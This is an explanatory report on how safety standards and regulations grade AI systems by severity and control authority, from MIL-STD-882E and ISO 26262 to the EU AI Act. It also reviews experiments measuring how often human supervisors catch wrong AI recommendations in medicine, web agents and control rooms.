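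For hardware, engineers combine severity with probability, on a scale from "frequent" down to "improbable", which usually means less than one in a million. The Department of Defense considers this unworkable for software, because engineers can't estimate from past data how likely a particular software function is to fail. Engineers therefore replace probability with the software's degree of control over the hardware. AI models differ slightly because engineers can measure a model's error rate on test data, although that rate may change in use.

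There are five software control categories:

| Category | What the software does | What can stop an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware | Nothing planned in advance |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | Independent safety mechanisms that have time to work, or the operator's prearranged response |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another device must complete, or supplies information for critical decisions | Several independent mechanisms for each hazard |
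| 4. Influential | Supplies safety-related information for an operator's decisions | Nothing needed, since no accident follows if the operator does nothing |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls such hardware nor supplies such information | Not applicable |

Software that recommends actions has no category of its own. A screen that tells an operator to act at once is in category 2 rather than "Influential", because if the screen is wrong or late, the accident happens. Category 2 also includes software that operates the equipment itself.

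Engineers then look up the control category and the severity in a matrix, which gives a "software criticality index" from 1 to 5.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

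The index determines the minimum analysis and testing, or "level of rigor". At index 1, engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. At index 2 they can leave out the code analysis, and at index 3 the design analysis as well. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing. Index 5 requires nothing further once safety engineers have confirmed that the software does not affect safety.

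### One faulty function, placed twice

Suppose the electricity company from the first section applied this matrix to its demand model. A faulty meter can make the model disconnect 40,000 customers unnecessarily. Some of them may depend on ventilators at home, so somebody could die, which makes the severity catastrophic.

If the model operates the switches and nothing else can intervene, it belongs in category 1 and gets index 1. If an operator has to press a button to complete the command, and other independent mechanisms also guard against a wrong disconnection, it belongs in category 3 and gets index 2. Index 2 lets the engineers skip the code analysis, but they still have to analyse the requirements, architecture and design, and test the software just as deeply.

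The difference is larger if the worst outcome is critical, such as a few people being hospitalized. The automatic version still gets index 1, but the recommender gets index 3, and its engineers can skip both the design analysis and the code analysis. Under the matrix, human approval therefore reduces the required analysis less when an accident could kill someone.

The other kind of error is a missed shortage. Whitford (2015), in *MIL-STD-882E Software System Safety Tutorial*, points out that severity and control category can differ between failures of the same function. If the operators rely on the model to warn them and must act immediately when it does, the warning function belongs in category 2. A missed shortage can lead to a regional blackout, so the index is 1, the same as for the automatic version. On this reading, the company has to analyse the recommender's code after all. That seems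 right, since misses are harder for an operator to catch than false alarms.

A company can't avoid this by calling its recommender "influential". Whitford notes that category 4 applies only to "safety-related" information, and the standard uses that term only for marginal and negligible severities. This leaves no obvious use for the two cells of the matrix that cover influential software with critical or catastrophic outcomes.

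The index measures how much work the software needs, not how risky it is, but skipping that work affects the recorded risk. A programme manager who skips index 1 tasks must record the software's contribution to risk as "high", or as "serious" for index 2 tasks. The manager must then either pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk. A user representative must agree before anyone in authority accepts a serious or high risk.

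### When a person counts as a safeguard

Category 3 requires independent mechanisms, and Tran and colleagues define independence strictly. Two controllers are independent if they receive data from different sources, make their own decisions, take their own actions, were built separately, and run and fail separately. They count human action as a possible controller. An operator who compares the model's estimate with the current on the line meets at least the data condition. An operator whose whole screen depends on the faulty meter doesn't, so the function falls back to category 2 or 1. For a catastrophic outcome, both of those categories have an index of 1, the same as with no operator.

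A separate part of the standard ranks ways of reducing a risk, from most to least effective:

1. Eliminate the hazard by choosing a different design.
2. Alter the design to make the accident rarer or less severe.
3. Add engineered features that interrupt the accident.
4. Add devices that warn people.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

A limit that blocks any command to disconnect more than 5,000 customers would rank third. A warning on the operator's screen ranks fourth, and a training course on automation bias ranks last. Programmes should avoid relying only on measures from the last group if the outcome could be critical or catastrophic. No amount of training or warning can justify claiming that a hazard no longer exists.

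This ranking is somewhat at odds with the control categories, in which adding a person can reduce the required work. In *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)*, Smith (2018) compares an operator with hardware safeguards using fault trees, diagrams that combine the probabilities of separate failures into the probability of an accident. Smith assumes that the software always fails, that a piece of hardware fails once in 10,000 times, and that an operator errs once in 1,000 times. The probability of an accident is then 1 in 1,000 if the operator is the only safeguard, and 1 in 100 million if two independent hardware mechanisms replace the operator.

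Smith advises engineers who want a less demanding category to consider adding hardware controls or operator verification, which could save the expense of analysing code, though he notes that operators can't intervene in every system. The advice follows the logic of the standard, but it gives companies a financial reason to assign someone to watch a screen. The saving also depends on the assumption that operators miss only 1 failure in 1,000, which Smith describes as a nominal value. If the operator misses 45% of failures, as the supervisor in the earlier worked example did, the accident is 450 times as likely as the fault tree shows.

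### Controllability in cars

The American military standard, MIL-STD-882E, gives little guidance on estimating whether a person can prevent an accident. Car engineers make such estimates under the international standard ISO 26262. Engineers can use the two standards together, and *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) describes how to apply the car standard to military vehicles.

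Under ISO 26262, engineers imagine a malfunction in a particular driving situation and rate how badly it could injure people (S1 to S3), how often cars are in that situation (E1 to E4), and whether the driver or other people on the road could avoid the harm. The last rating is called "controllability". C0 is for malfunctions that practically anyone can deal with. At C1, at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, at C2 at least 90% could, and at C3 fewer than 90% could.

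The three ratings together give an "automotive safety integrity level", from A, the least demanding, to D. Suppose a lane-keeping system wrongly steers towards oncoming traffic. The injuries could be fatal (S3), and cars spend much of their life on such roads (E4). If the steering force is too strong for many drivers to resist, the rating is C3 and the function needs level D. If 90% of drivers can hold their lane against the force, the function needs level C, and if 99% can, it needs level B.

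A carmaker can therefore reduce the required level by limiting the steering force, which leaves the error rate the same but makes errors easier for people to correct. The same approach might help in a control room. A company could disconnect districts one at a time, pausing after each, so that an operator has a chance to stop a wrong command before it reaches most customers.

The standard's guidance on testing shows how hard it is to establish even a modest catch rate. It lets engineers support a C2 rating by testing 20 drivers, all of whom must cope with the malfunction. By the same kind of bound as in an audit of AI outputs, 20 successes in a row show with 95% confidence that at least 85% of drivers can cope, slightly less than the 90% in the definition. Establishing 90% this way would take 29 drivers without a failure, and 99% would take 299.

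When engineers rate controllability, they also assume that the driver has a licence, obeys the law and isn't tired. But real drivers are sometimes tired, and a driver who has watched a reliable system steer for an hour may not be ready to take the wheel. If a car has no driver, nobody inside can correct a steering fault, so the engineers usually have to assume C3.

ISO 26262 is also limited to malfunctions. A vision model that works as designed but mistakes a cyclist for a shadow has not malfunctioned in this sense. Such errors fall under a companion standard, ISO 21448, which covers hazards caused by limits in a system's performance. Most ordinary errors by AI models are of this kind.

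### The operator who answers an alarm

Chemical plants and refineries use layer-of-protection analysis, in which engineers assign a probability that the operator will fail to stop an accident. They start with how often something goes wrong and multiply by the probability that each independent layer of protection, including the operator, fails to stop it. The American Center for Chemical Process Safety set out the method in *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001).

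Suppose a cooling pump fails once in ten years, and the tank it cools will then burst unless an operator responds correctly to an alarm or a relief valve opens. If the operator fails one time in ten and the valve fails one time in a hundred, the tank will burst 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. If the company's target is once in 100,000 years, it needs another layer of protection, such as an automatic trip, because it can't meet the target by simply claiming that its operators fail less often.

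A failure probability of 0.1 is the usual credit for an operator's response to an alarm. In the terms used here, it is a catch rate of 90%. The international standard for process safety systems, IEC 61511, similarly limits the credit for a layer that depends on the plant's ordinary control system to a factor of ten. An operator earns the credit only under fairly strict conditions:

- The alarm clearly shows that action is necessary, and somebody is always there to receive it.
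- The response is simple, and the company has written it down and trained its operators in it.
- The operator has enough time, which means at least ten minutes in the Center's handbook and more under many companies' own rules.
- The alarm doesn't depend on the sensor or equipment whose failure started the trouble.
- The company can audit the response, for example with drills and records.

If an operator doesn't meet the conditions, engineers give them no credit, and the tank in the example would burst ten times as often.

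A person who supervises an AI recommender would often not meet this method's requirements for credit. In the electricity example, the instruction to disconnect comes from the same meter that caused the error, so the alarm isn't independent. The operator also has to judge whether the proposal is correct, which is harder than following a response in a manual. And if the model misses a shortage, there may be no alarm. An engineer trained in this method would probably give the operator credit for responding to a separate alarm on the line current, but not for approving or rejecting the model's proposals.

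The methods differ widely in how often they allow for human failure:

| Source of the assumption | Failures that get past the person, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Smith's fault trees | 1 |
| ISO 26262, rating C1 | At most 10 |
| ISO 26262, rating C2 | At most 100 |
| Layer-of-protection analysis | 100 |

The tasks also differ, so the figures needn't agree. A driver who corrects the steering gets immediate feedback from the road, while a plant operator may have to interpret a dial. But Smith's operator and the refinery operator have much the same task, carrying out a prearranged action after an alarm, and Smith's is supposedly a hundred times as reliable. If Smith's fault tree used the refinery figure, the probability of the accident would be 1 in 10. By his rule of thumb, it would then be unclear whether the software was semi-autonomous or fully autonomous.

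### Nuclear plants and industrial control systems

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has adapted the idea of control categories to AI. Nextgov's *Regulatory Agency Issues First Document Addressing AI in Nuclear Operations* (2022) reported that a draft plan sorted systems by how people and machines interact, from Level 1, where people lead the decision-making, to Level 4, where machines decide with full autonomy. The amount of regulation would vary with the level.

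The NRC's draft *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* became final in 2023. At Level 1, AI supplies insight or guidance that doesn't affect the safety or control of the plant. At Level 2, it makes recommendations that could affect safety, which a person checks and carries out. At Level 3, it makes decisions and runs operations under human oversight. The line between systems that recommend and systems that decide automatically therefore falls between Levels 2 and 3.

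The levels are a planning tool, not a set of licensing rules, and they cover severity only by separating systems that can affect plant safety from those that can't. The nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States have published joint principles that also address severity (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024). According to GlobalSpec's *Guidelines cover AI use in the nuclear sector*, the principles discuss how to manage a system based on the consequences of its failure and its level of autonomy, which are the two factors in the military matrix.

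New rules may not follow soon. In Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), an NRC data scientist said that a review had found the existing regulations flexible enough to cover many uses of AI, though the agency was looking at more precise requirements. (Since an executive order of 29 September 2026, the NRC has been replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its publications, so its newer documents may use that term.)

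For other infrastructure, the main recent advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which isn't binding. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and switches.

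The agencies advise that AI such as large language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions for operational technology. A language model can produce a false pressure reading as fluently as a true one, so its mistakes are hard to spot. The advice is more categorical than the military standard, which allows any software if the programme does enough analysis and testing or formally accepts the risk.

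The advice is less clear about language models that only propose. If a model summarises 200 alarms for an operator and leaves out the one that matters, the operator still makes the safety decision but bases it on the summary. CISA and its partners want people to keep oversight of AI in these systems, and they want the equipment to be able to carry on safely if the AI fails. They also name two risks relevant to honest error. Models of an industrial process can drift away from the real process over time, and AI can lead to safety procedures being bypassed.

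### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding and classifies systems mainly by their use. Annex III lists "high-risk" uses. One entry covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The 2024 text defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property.

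The electricity company's model would very probably count as a safety component, because its purpose is to protect the network from overload. It would count whether it operated the switches or only advised, so classification under European law depends first on the consequences of failure rather than on who controls the switches. The Act's explanatory recitals give as examples systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. They also describe safety components as protecting the infrastructure without being necessary for it to function. A model that schedules power stations every day might therefore fall outside the category, although a bad schedule can also cause a shortage.

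Under Article 6(3), whether a system is high-risk depends partly on its control authority. A system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The exemption covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task; improve the result of work a person has already completed; detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, but do not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review; or prepare for an assessment. It never covers a system that profiles individuals. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons.

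Software that puts meter readings into a standard format could qualify, but a recommender that proposes disconnecting a district could hardly do so, because its purpose is to influence the decision. Tools that merely "prepare" a decision are borderline. For instance, a program that sorts faults by urgency may in practice determine which ones the operators see before the end of a shift. Whether it materially influences them depends on their behaviour, but the provider has to answer that question before the system goes on sale, when there may be no behaviour to observe.

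Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Its aim, quoted in *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025), is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions particularly for systems that make recommendations. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority.

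The Act doesn't ban automatic operation, as *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) stresses. The paper adds that the oversight measures can include built-in limits that the system cannot override, which are in effect independent safeguards. It proposes four arrangements for AI in infrastructure. An AI can act without routine human involvement where people cannot react fast enough, as in balancing electrical loads within milliseconds. The AI can act under supervision in steady operation and predictive maintenance. It needs a person's approval for decisions with serious consequences, such as how to restore service after a failure. In a crisis, people set the goals and limits within which it works.

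This division of labour is sensible, but it doesn't rank by severity. Stopping a cascade of electrical failures is among the most consequential tasks in grid operation, and Sharma and Pursiainen assign it to the fully automatic arrangement because the time to intervene is too short for any other. They make this conditional on safety by design. The military matrix also permits an autonomous function with a catastrophic outcome, but requires the most work for it.

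None of these duties yet applies to infrastructure. The high-risk rules for Annex III were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, 2026), the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as machinery.

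### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of an AI system to make human oversight possible, but doesn't specify how many errors the supervisors must catch. A refinery, by comparison, has to justify every tenfold reduction in risk that it attributes to its operators.

Ben Green, an American technology policy researcher, objects to rules of this type in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies. He argues that, on the available evidence, people "are unable to perform the desired oversight functions", and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms without addressing what is wrong with them. An agency can answer complaints about its software by saying that an official makes the final decision, and the official takes the blame if that decision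 is wrong.

The second criticism can hold even if supervisors prevent some errors. Suppose caseworkers get 600 out of 10,000 decisions wrong. Their agency considers software that would get 1,000 wrong, and approves it only because the law requires a person to review the output. If the reviewers catch 20% of the errors and never reject a correct decision, they prevent 200 errors, but 800 remain, a third more than before the agency bought the software.

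Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to show that using an algorithm for the decision is appropriate at all, and that evidence supports any human oversight it proposes. The public could then review the plan before the agency went ahead.

Defenders of oversight rules reply that the weaknesses Green describes are reasons to improve supervision. Johann Laux, a legal scholar, accepts in his work on the AI Act that supervisors may lack competence or have bad incentives. He proposes building distrust of them into the institutions, for example by requiring them to justify their decisions and by limiting their terms. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite Green but still want human oversight, at a level that matches the risk. They argue for rigorous training, regular reviews, and the authority to question the system's output, though they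 concede that humans may have little room to override an AI in practice. Another argument is that Article 14 calls for oversight to be effective, so a company whose supervisors approve everything could be breaking the law.

That last argument depends on how well the rules are enforced. An inspector can easily check that a stop button exists and that the operators attended a course, but neither shows whether the operators would notice a false meter reading. Green's objection also applies more strongly to some systems than to others. He writes about government decisions on people, where the official often has only the same file as the algorithm and may never learn whether the decision was right. A grid operator can check other instruments and finds out fairly soon if the power fails.

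The two sides disagree less about what to do than they seem to, since Green would allow human oversight where evidence supports it. Under that approach, the electricity company would test its operators with planted errors in a simulator before connecting the model to anything.

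## Experiments on how often people catch wrong recommendations

Researchers test how well people supervise AI by asking them to make a series of decisions, such as whether an X-ray shows a tumour, and giving them AI advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong. They then compare the participants' accuracy with what people achieve without advice.

This kind of experiment can measure both the catch rate and how much better or worse people do with the AI's advice than without it. People get many hard cases wrong by themselves, so a low catch rate doesn't prove that the AI misled them.

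In an eye-tracking study, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the median reader found 71% of the cancers the AI missed when working without it, and 39% when working with it. Out of 100 such cancers, a reader using the AI would overlook about 61, which is 32 more than without it.

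The 39% catch rate is the relevant figure for a hospital deciding whether to let the AI screen alone, because the AI alone would find none of these cancers. If a hospital's readers currently work without AI, the comparison is between the loss of 32 percentage points and the cancers that the AI helps them find. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats the result as only a signal, because the study was small and its test set contained far more AI errors than usual.

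People can also give the AI's wrong answer without having seen it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every conversation and proposed diagnoses, but the doctors saw its proposals in only about half of the consultations, chosen at random. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of the consultations where the doctor could see it and 38.8% of those where the doctor couldn't.

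Most of this agreement was therefore correlated error: the doctor and the AI made the same mistake based on the same conversation. The remaining 17-point difference may be due to the AI's influence, but it wasn't statistically significant.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Sánchez considers the experiment in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) the clearest on automation bias in diagnosis. In it, 27 radiologists gave each of 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. They saw a suggested category for each image, which they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

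| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced radiologists corrected two or three of the 12 wrong suggestions on average, and very experienced ones corrected five or six. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious an image was. They scored 4.0 on the researchers' scale of this bias, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

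Even when the suggestion was right, the radiologists chose a different category about one time in five. Under the earlier break-even formula, which counts these wrong overrides, checking by an inexperienced radiologist reduces total errors only if the AI is wrong more than about 51% of the time, assuming all errors are equally serious. For a very experienced radiologist, the threshold is 28%. The simulated AI was wrong on 30% of the last 40 images, so the very experienced group did slightly better than someone who accepted every suggestion, and the other two groups did worse.

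A missed cancer in breast screening is much worse than a needless second look. Some of the overrides may also have been small disagreements between neighbouring categories.

The study has other limits. Its "AI" was a set of suggestions that the researchers had prepared, and a real product's mistakes might be easier or harder to recognise. Sánchez adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's health depended on the answers. The researchers also acknowledge, according to the magazine Diagnostic Imaging, that they didn't test radiologists without the AI. The study therefore measures how often radiologists caught wrong suggestions, but not how many of the 12 images they would have misjudged without them. It is good evidence that experts can follow wrong suggestions, but it doesn't show how often they would do so in an ordinary clinic.

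### Advice from language models

Doctors who have studied the weaknesses of AI might catch more of its errors. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) is the protocol for a randomised trial designed to test this with ChatGPT-4o. The trial ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025, according to its preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Each worked through six written cases and could consult the model or ignore it. Half received sound suggestions, while the other half received suggestions with serious errors in three of the six cases.

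According to the newsletter AI-Rx, mean diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the group that received sound suggestions and 73.3% in the group that received errors in three of the six cases. The gap is 11.6 points, but the newsletter gives it as 14, perhaps after a statistical adjustment. If the scores average all six cases and the errors affected only the three that contained them, accuracy on those three fell by about 23 points.

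Both groups had advice, so the gap between them reflects both the harm from bad advice and the missed benefit of good advice. The trial included no untrained physicians, as Sánchez points out, so it can't show how many errors, if any, the course prevented. It therefore doesn't support a conclusion as strong as AI-Rx's, that automation bias "isn't an education problem".

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested non-specialists recruited online on questions ranging from factual searches and long reading passages to graduate-level science. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI. On the questions where the model was least confident, 46 participants saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The researchers compared their accuracy with that of people who answered the same questions without the suggestions.

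| | Model right (46 questions) | Model wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without suggestions | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Accuracy with suggestions | 60.9% | 24.6% |

Participants adopted a suggestion 77.0% of the time when the model was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong. They missed so many errors mainly because the questions were hard, rather than because of automation bias. On the questions that the model got wrong, people with suggestions were slightly more accurate than people without them, though the difference could be chance.

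The participants who rejected the suggestions in these cases were right only 28.9% of the time. Those who adopted one were right 22.0% of the time, presumably because the model's second choice was sometimes the right answer. Rejecting an error is therefore easier than correcting it, and whether the supervisor has to do both depends on the task. A doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the right one, while an operator who rejects a needless disconnection has already prevented the harm. If rejection had been enough in this experiment, the catch rate would have been at least 39%.

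On the full set of 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of unaided people was right 49.9% of the time. The people were right and the model was wrong on 8.9% of questions, which is about 29% of the model's errors. These people could not have caught more than that by answering for themselves, even if somebody had known exactly when to ask them. The best rule for choosing between the two answers, based on the confidence of the model and the people, raised accuracy to only 69.3%.

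### Checking an AI agent's record of its work

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, for example by searching several websites and combining what it finds. Many agents give the user a trace, a record of these steps with explanations and screenshots. In principle, a supervisor can use the trace to see where an error came from, which they couldn't do with only a suggestion.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people oversee Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

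Participants in the initial study used the agent themselves. In one task they had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

Next, the researchers added one of three short summaries, made by hand, and asked participants whether a finished answer was correct. The full trace stayed on screen, and participants consulted it most often when they had the checklist.

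| Type of summary | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Short text with links to the evidence | 52% | 83% |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

Each summary came with different tasks and only two wrong answers, so the ranking is uncertain. Participants' explanations of their mistakes are more informative. They often said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart draws attention to the agent's plan, which can be sensible even when one step fails.

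The final study compared the ordinary trace with a new display that linked the checklist to the trace and highlighted the relevant evidence. Half of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% with the ordinary trace to 77.1% with the new display, but the published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The whole improvement came from accepting two more right answers.

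With the new display, participants who recognised an error took 230 seconds on average instead of 271, which would help when there is little time to intervene. But those who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. That could do harm outside the laboratory, since a confident supervisor has less reason to ask a colleague. Both differences are rough estimates because there were so few participants.

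The catch rates in these experiments mostly lie between 20% and 65%. Engineers who use layer-of-protection analysis assume that an operator who answers an alarm succeeds 90% of the time. That operator has a clear signal and a rehearsed response, while the participants had to find a mistake in advice that looked plausible. The experiments therefore support the engineers' practice of not counting a person as a safeguard when the task is less clear than answering an alarm.

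### What pooled experiments find

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. With more automation, people performed better and tended to have less work as long as the system functioned. When it failed, they performed worse, and they also had a poorer understanding of what was happening. These problems were most likely when automation went beyond analysing information to choosing actions.

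This matters for the choice between a recommender and an automatic decision system, because a recommender also chooses an action, even though it can't carry it out. If the electricity company kept a human approver, it would avoid immediate harm from a wrong command, but its operators might still lose some of their ability to cope with a failure. A display that estimates demand and leaves the decision to the operator would be safer in that respect, but less helpful on ordinary days.

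Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, compared people and AI working together with whichever of the two does better alone. According to a summary in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the analysis covered 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023, and the combinations did significantly worse on average. The losses came in tasks where people had to make a decision, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. The studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect.

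The result also depended on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. The combination usually beat both when people were more accurate, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The break-even formula predicts this pattern when all mistakes are equally harmful.

A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, quoted in Medical Economics, a magazine for doctors, similarly found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. The magazine also describes "algorithm aversion", the tendency to override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than people. About three quarters of studies on the subject found this tendency, and it was strongest among highly trained experts. The same person can show both automation bias, which lowers the catch rate in the formula, and algorithm aversion, which raises the rate of wrong overrides.

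*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that may be an example of aversion. Fifty physicians worked through difficult written cases, and half of the physicians could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that physicians may have asked GPT-4 poor questions or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but Sánchez notes that the trial didn't test these explanations.

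### Where people and AI did well together

The most favourable results come from large trials in real clinics. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with the standard method, and had 44% less reading to do. Radiologists correctly cleared the same share of healthy women with either method.

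MASAI also provides a check on the eye-tracking result. If radiologists had overlooked many cancers because the AI didn't flag them, more cancers should have caused symptoms before the next screening. The rate of such cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, which rules out a large increase. However, the trial had no AI-only group, so it can't show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught.

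Colonoscopy trials had similar results. Doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, while an AI marks suspicious spots on the video. In a trial with 685 patients, doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients with the AI and 40.4% without it. In another with 1,058 patients, they found adenomas in 29.1% with the AI and 20.3% without it.

Sánchez suggests that the AI helps in these tasks because its output is easy to check. A doctor can decide almost at once whether a marked spot matters, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it would also account for the poor results with hard questions and long traces. If the explanation is right, a control-room recommender that highlights two conflicting meter readings would be easier to supervise than one that only proposes a disconnection.

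The Spanish doctors did better with advice too, even though they sometimes gave the assistant's wrong diagnosis. They could submit up to three diagnoses per patient, and the right one was among them in an estimated 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. This comparison probably overstates the assistant's benefit, because the doctors couldn't use reference material in either condition. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

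### What makes people better or worse at catching errors

Experience helps people catch wrong recommendations, but not enough to rely on. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many errors as inexperienced ones, but still missed more than half. The two groups accepted correct suggestions about equally often. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of medical education, also reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often, and that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify.

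Explanations can help or do harm, depending on their form. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some radiologists worked without AI, and the rest saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms. A diagnosis with little or no explanation raised accuracy by 5 percentage points, and a list of five possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but either gain could be due to chance. A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points.

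Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the model's step-by-step reasoning helps physicians to identify and correct its errors, but their figures on wrong diagnoses give this little support. Radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model about 30% of the time when they saw its reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time when they saw hardly any explanation. When the model listed alternative diagnoses, they gave its wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. The model was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, in 80% of cases instead of 75%. In cases where all three forms of advice were equally right or equally wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant, so at least part of the gain seems to come from better advice. The clearest lesson for supervision is that a list of alternatives can make a wrong first choice more persuasive.

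People may catch more wrong recommendations if they see arguments for both sides. Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people to answer difficult questions with the help of GPT-4, and told them that it was right most of the time but not always. Half of them first read the model's arguments for each of the two possible answers. This group did better than the other on questions that the model got wrong, but not overall. If a model is right 75% of the time, for example, a 3-percentage-point drop in people's accuracy on the questions it gets right cancels a 9-point gain on the rest. Showing both arguments might still be worthwhile in a control room if uncaught errors are much more damaging than wrong overrides.

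In a separate study by the same group, participants could research GPT-4's long answers online, and afterwards they became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Extra time and information don't always make people more critical, since they can look mainly for evidence that supports what they have already read.

One remedy is to make people decide before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other designs that interrupt quick agreement, such as a delay before the advice appears. In an experiment with 199 people, participants relied less on wrong advice with these designs than with ordinary explanations. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so a company that chooses software by staff preference might well choose the less safe version.

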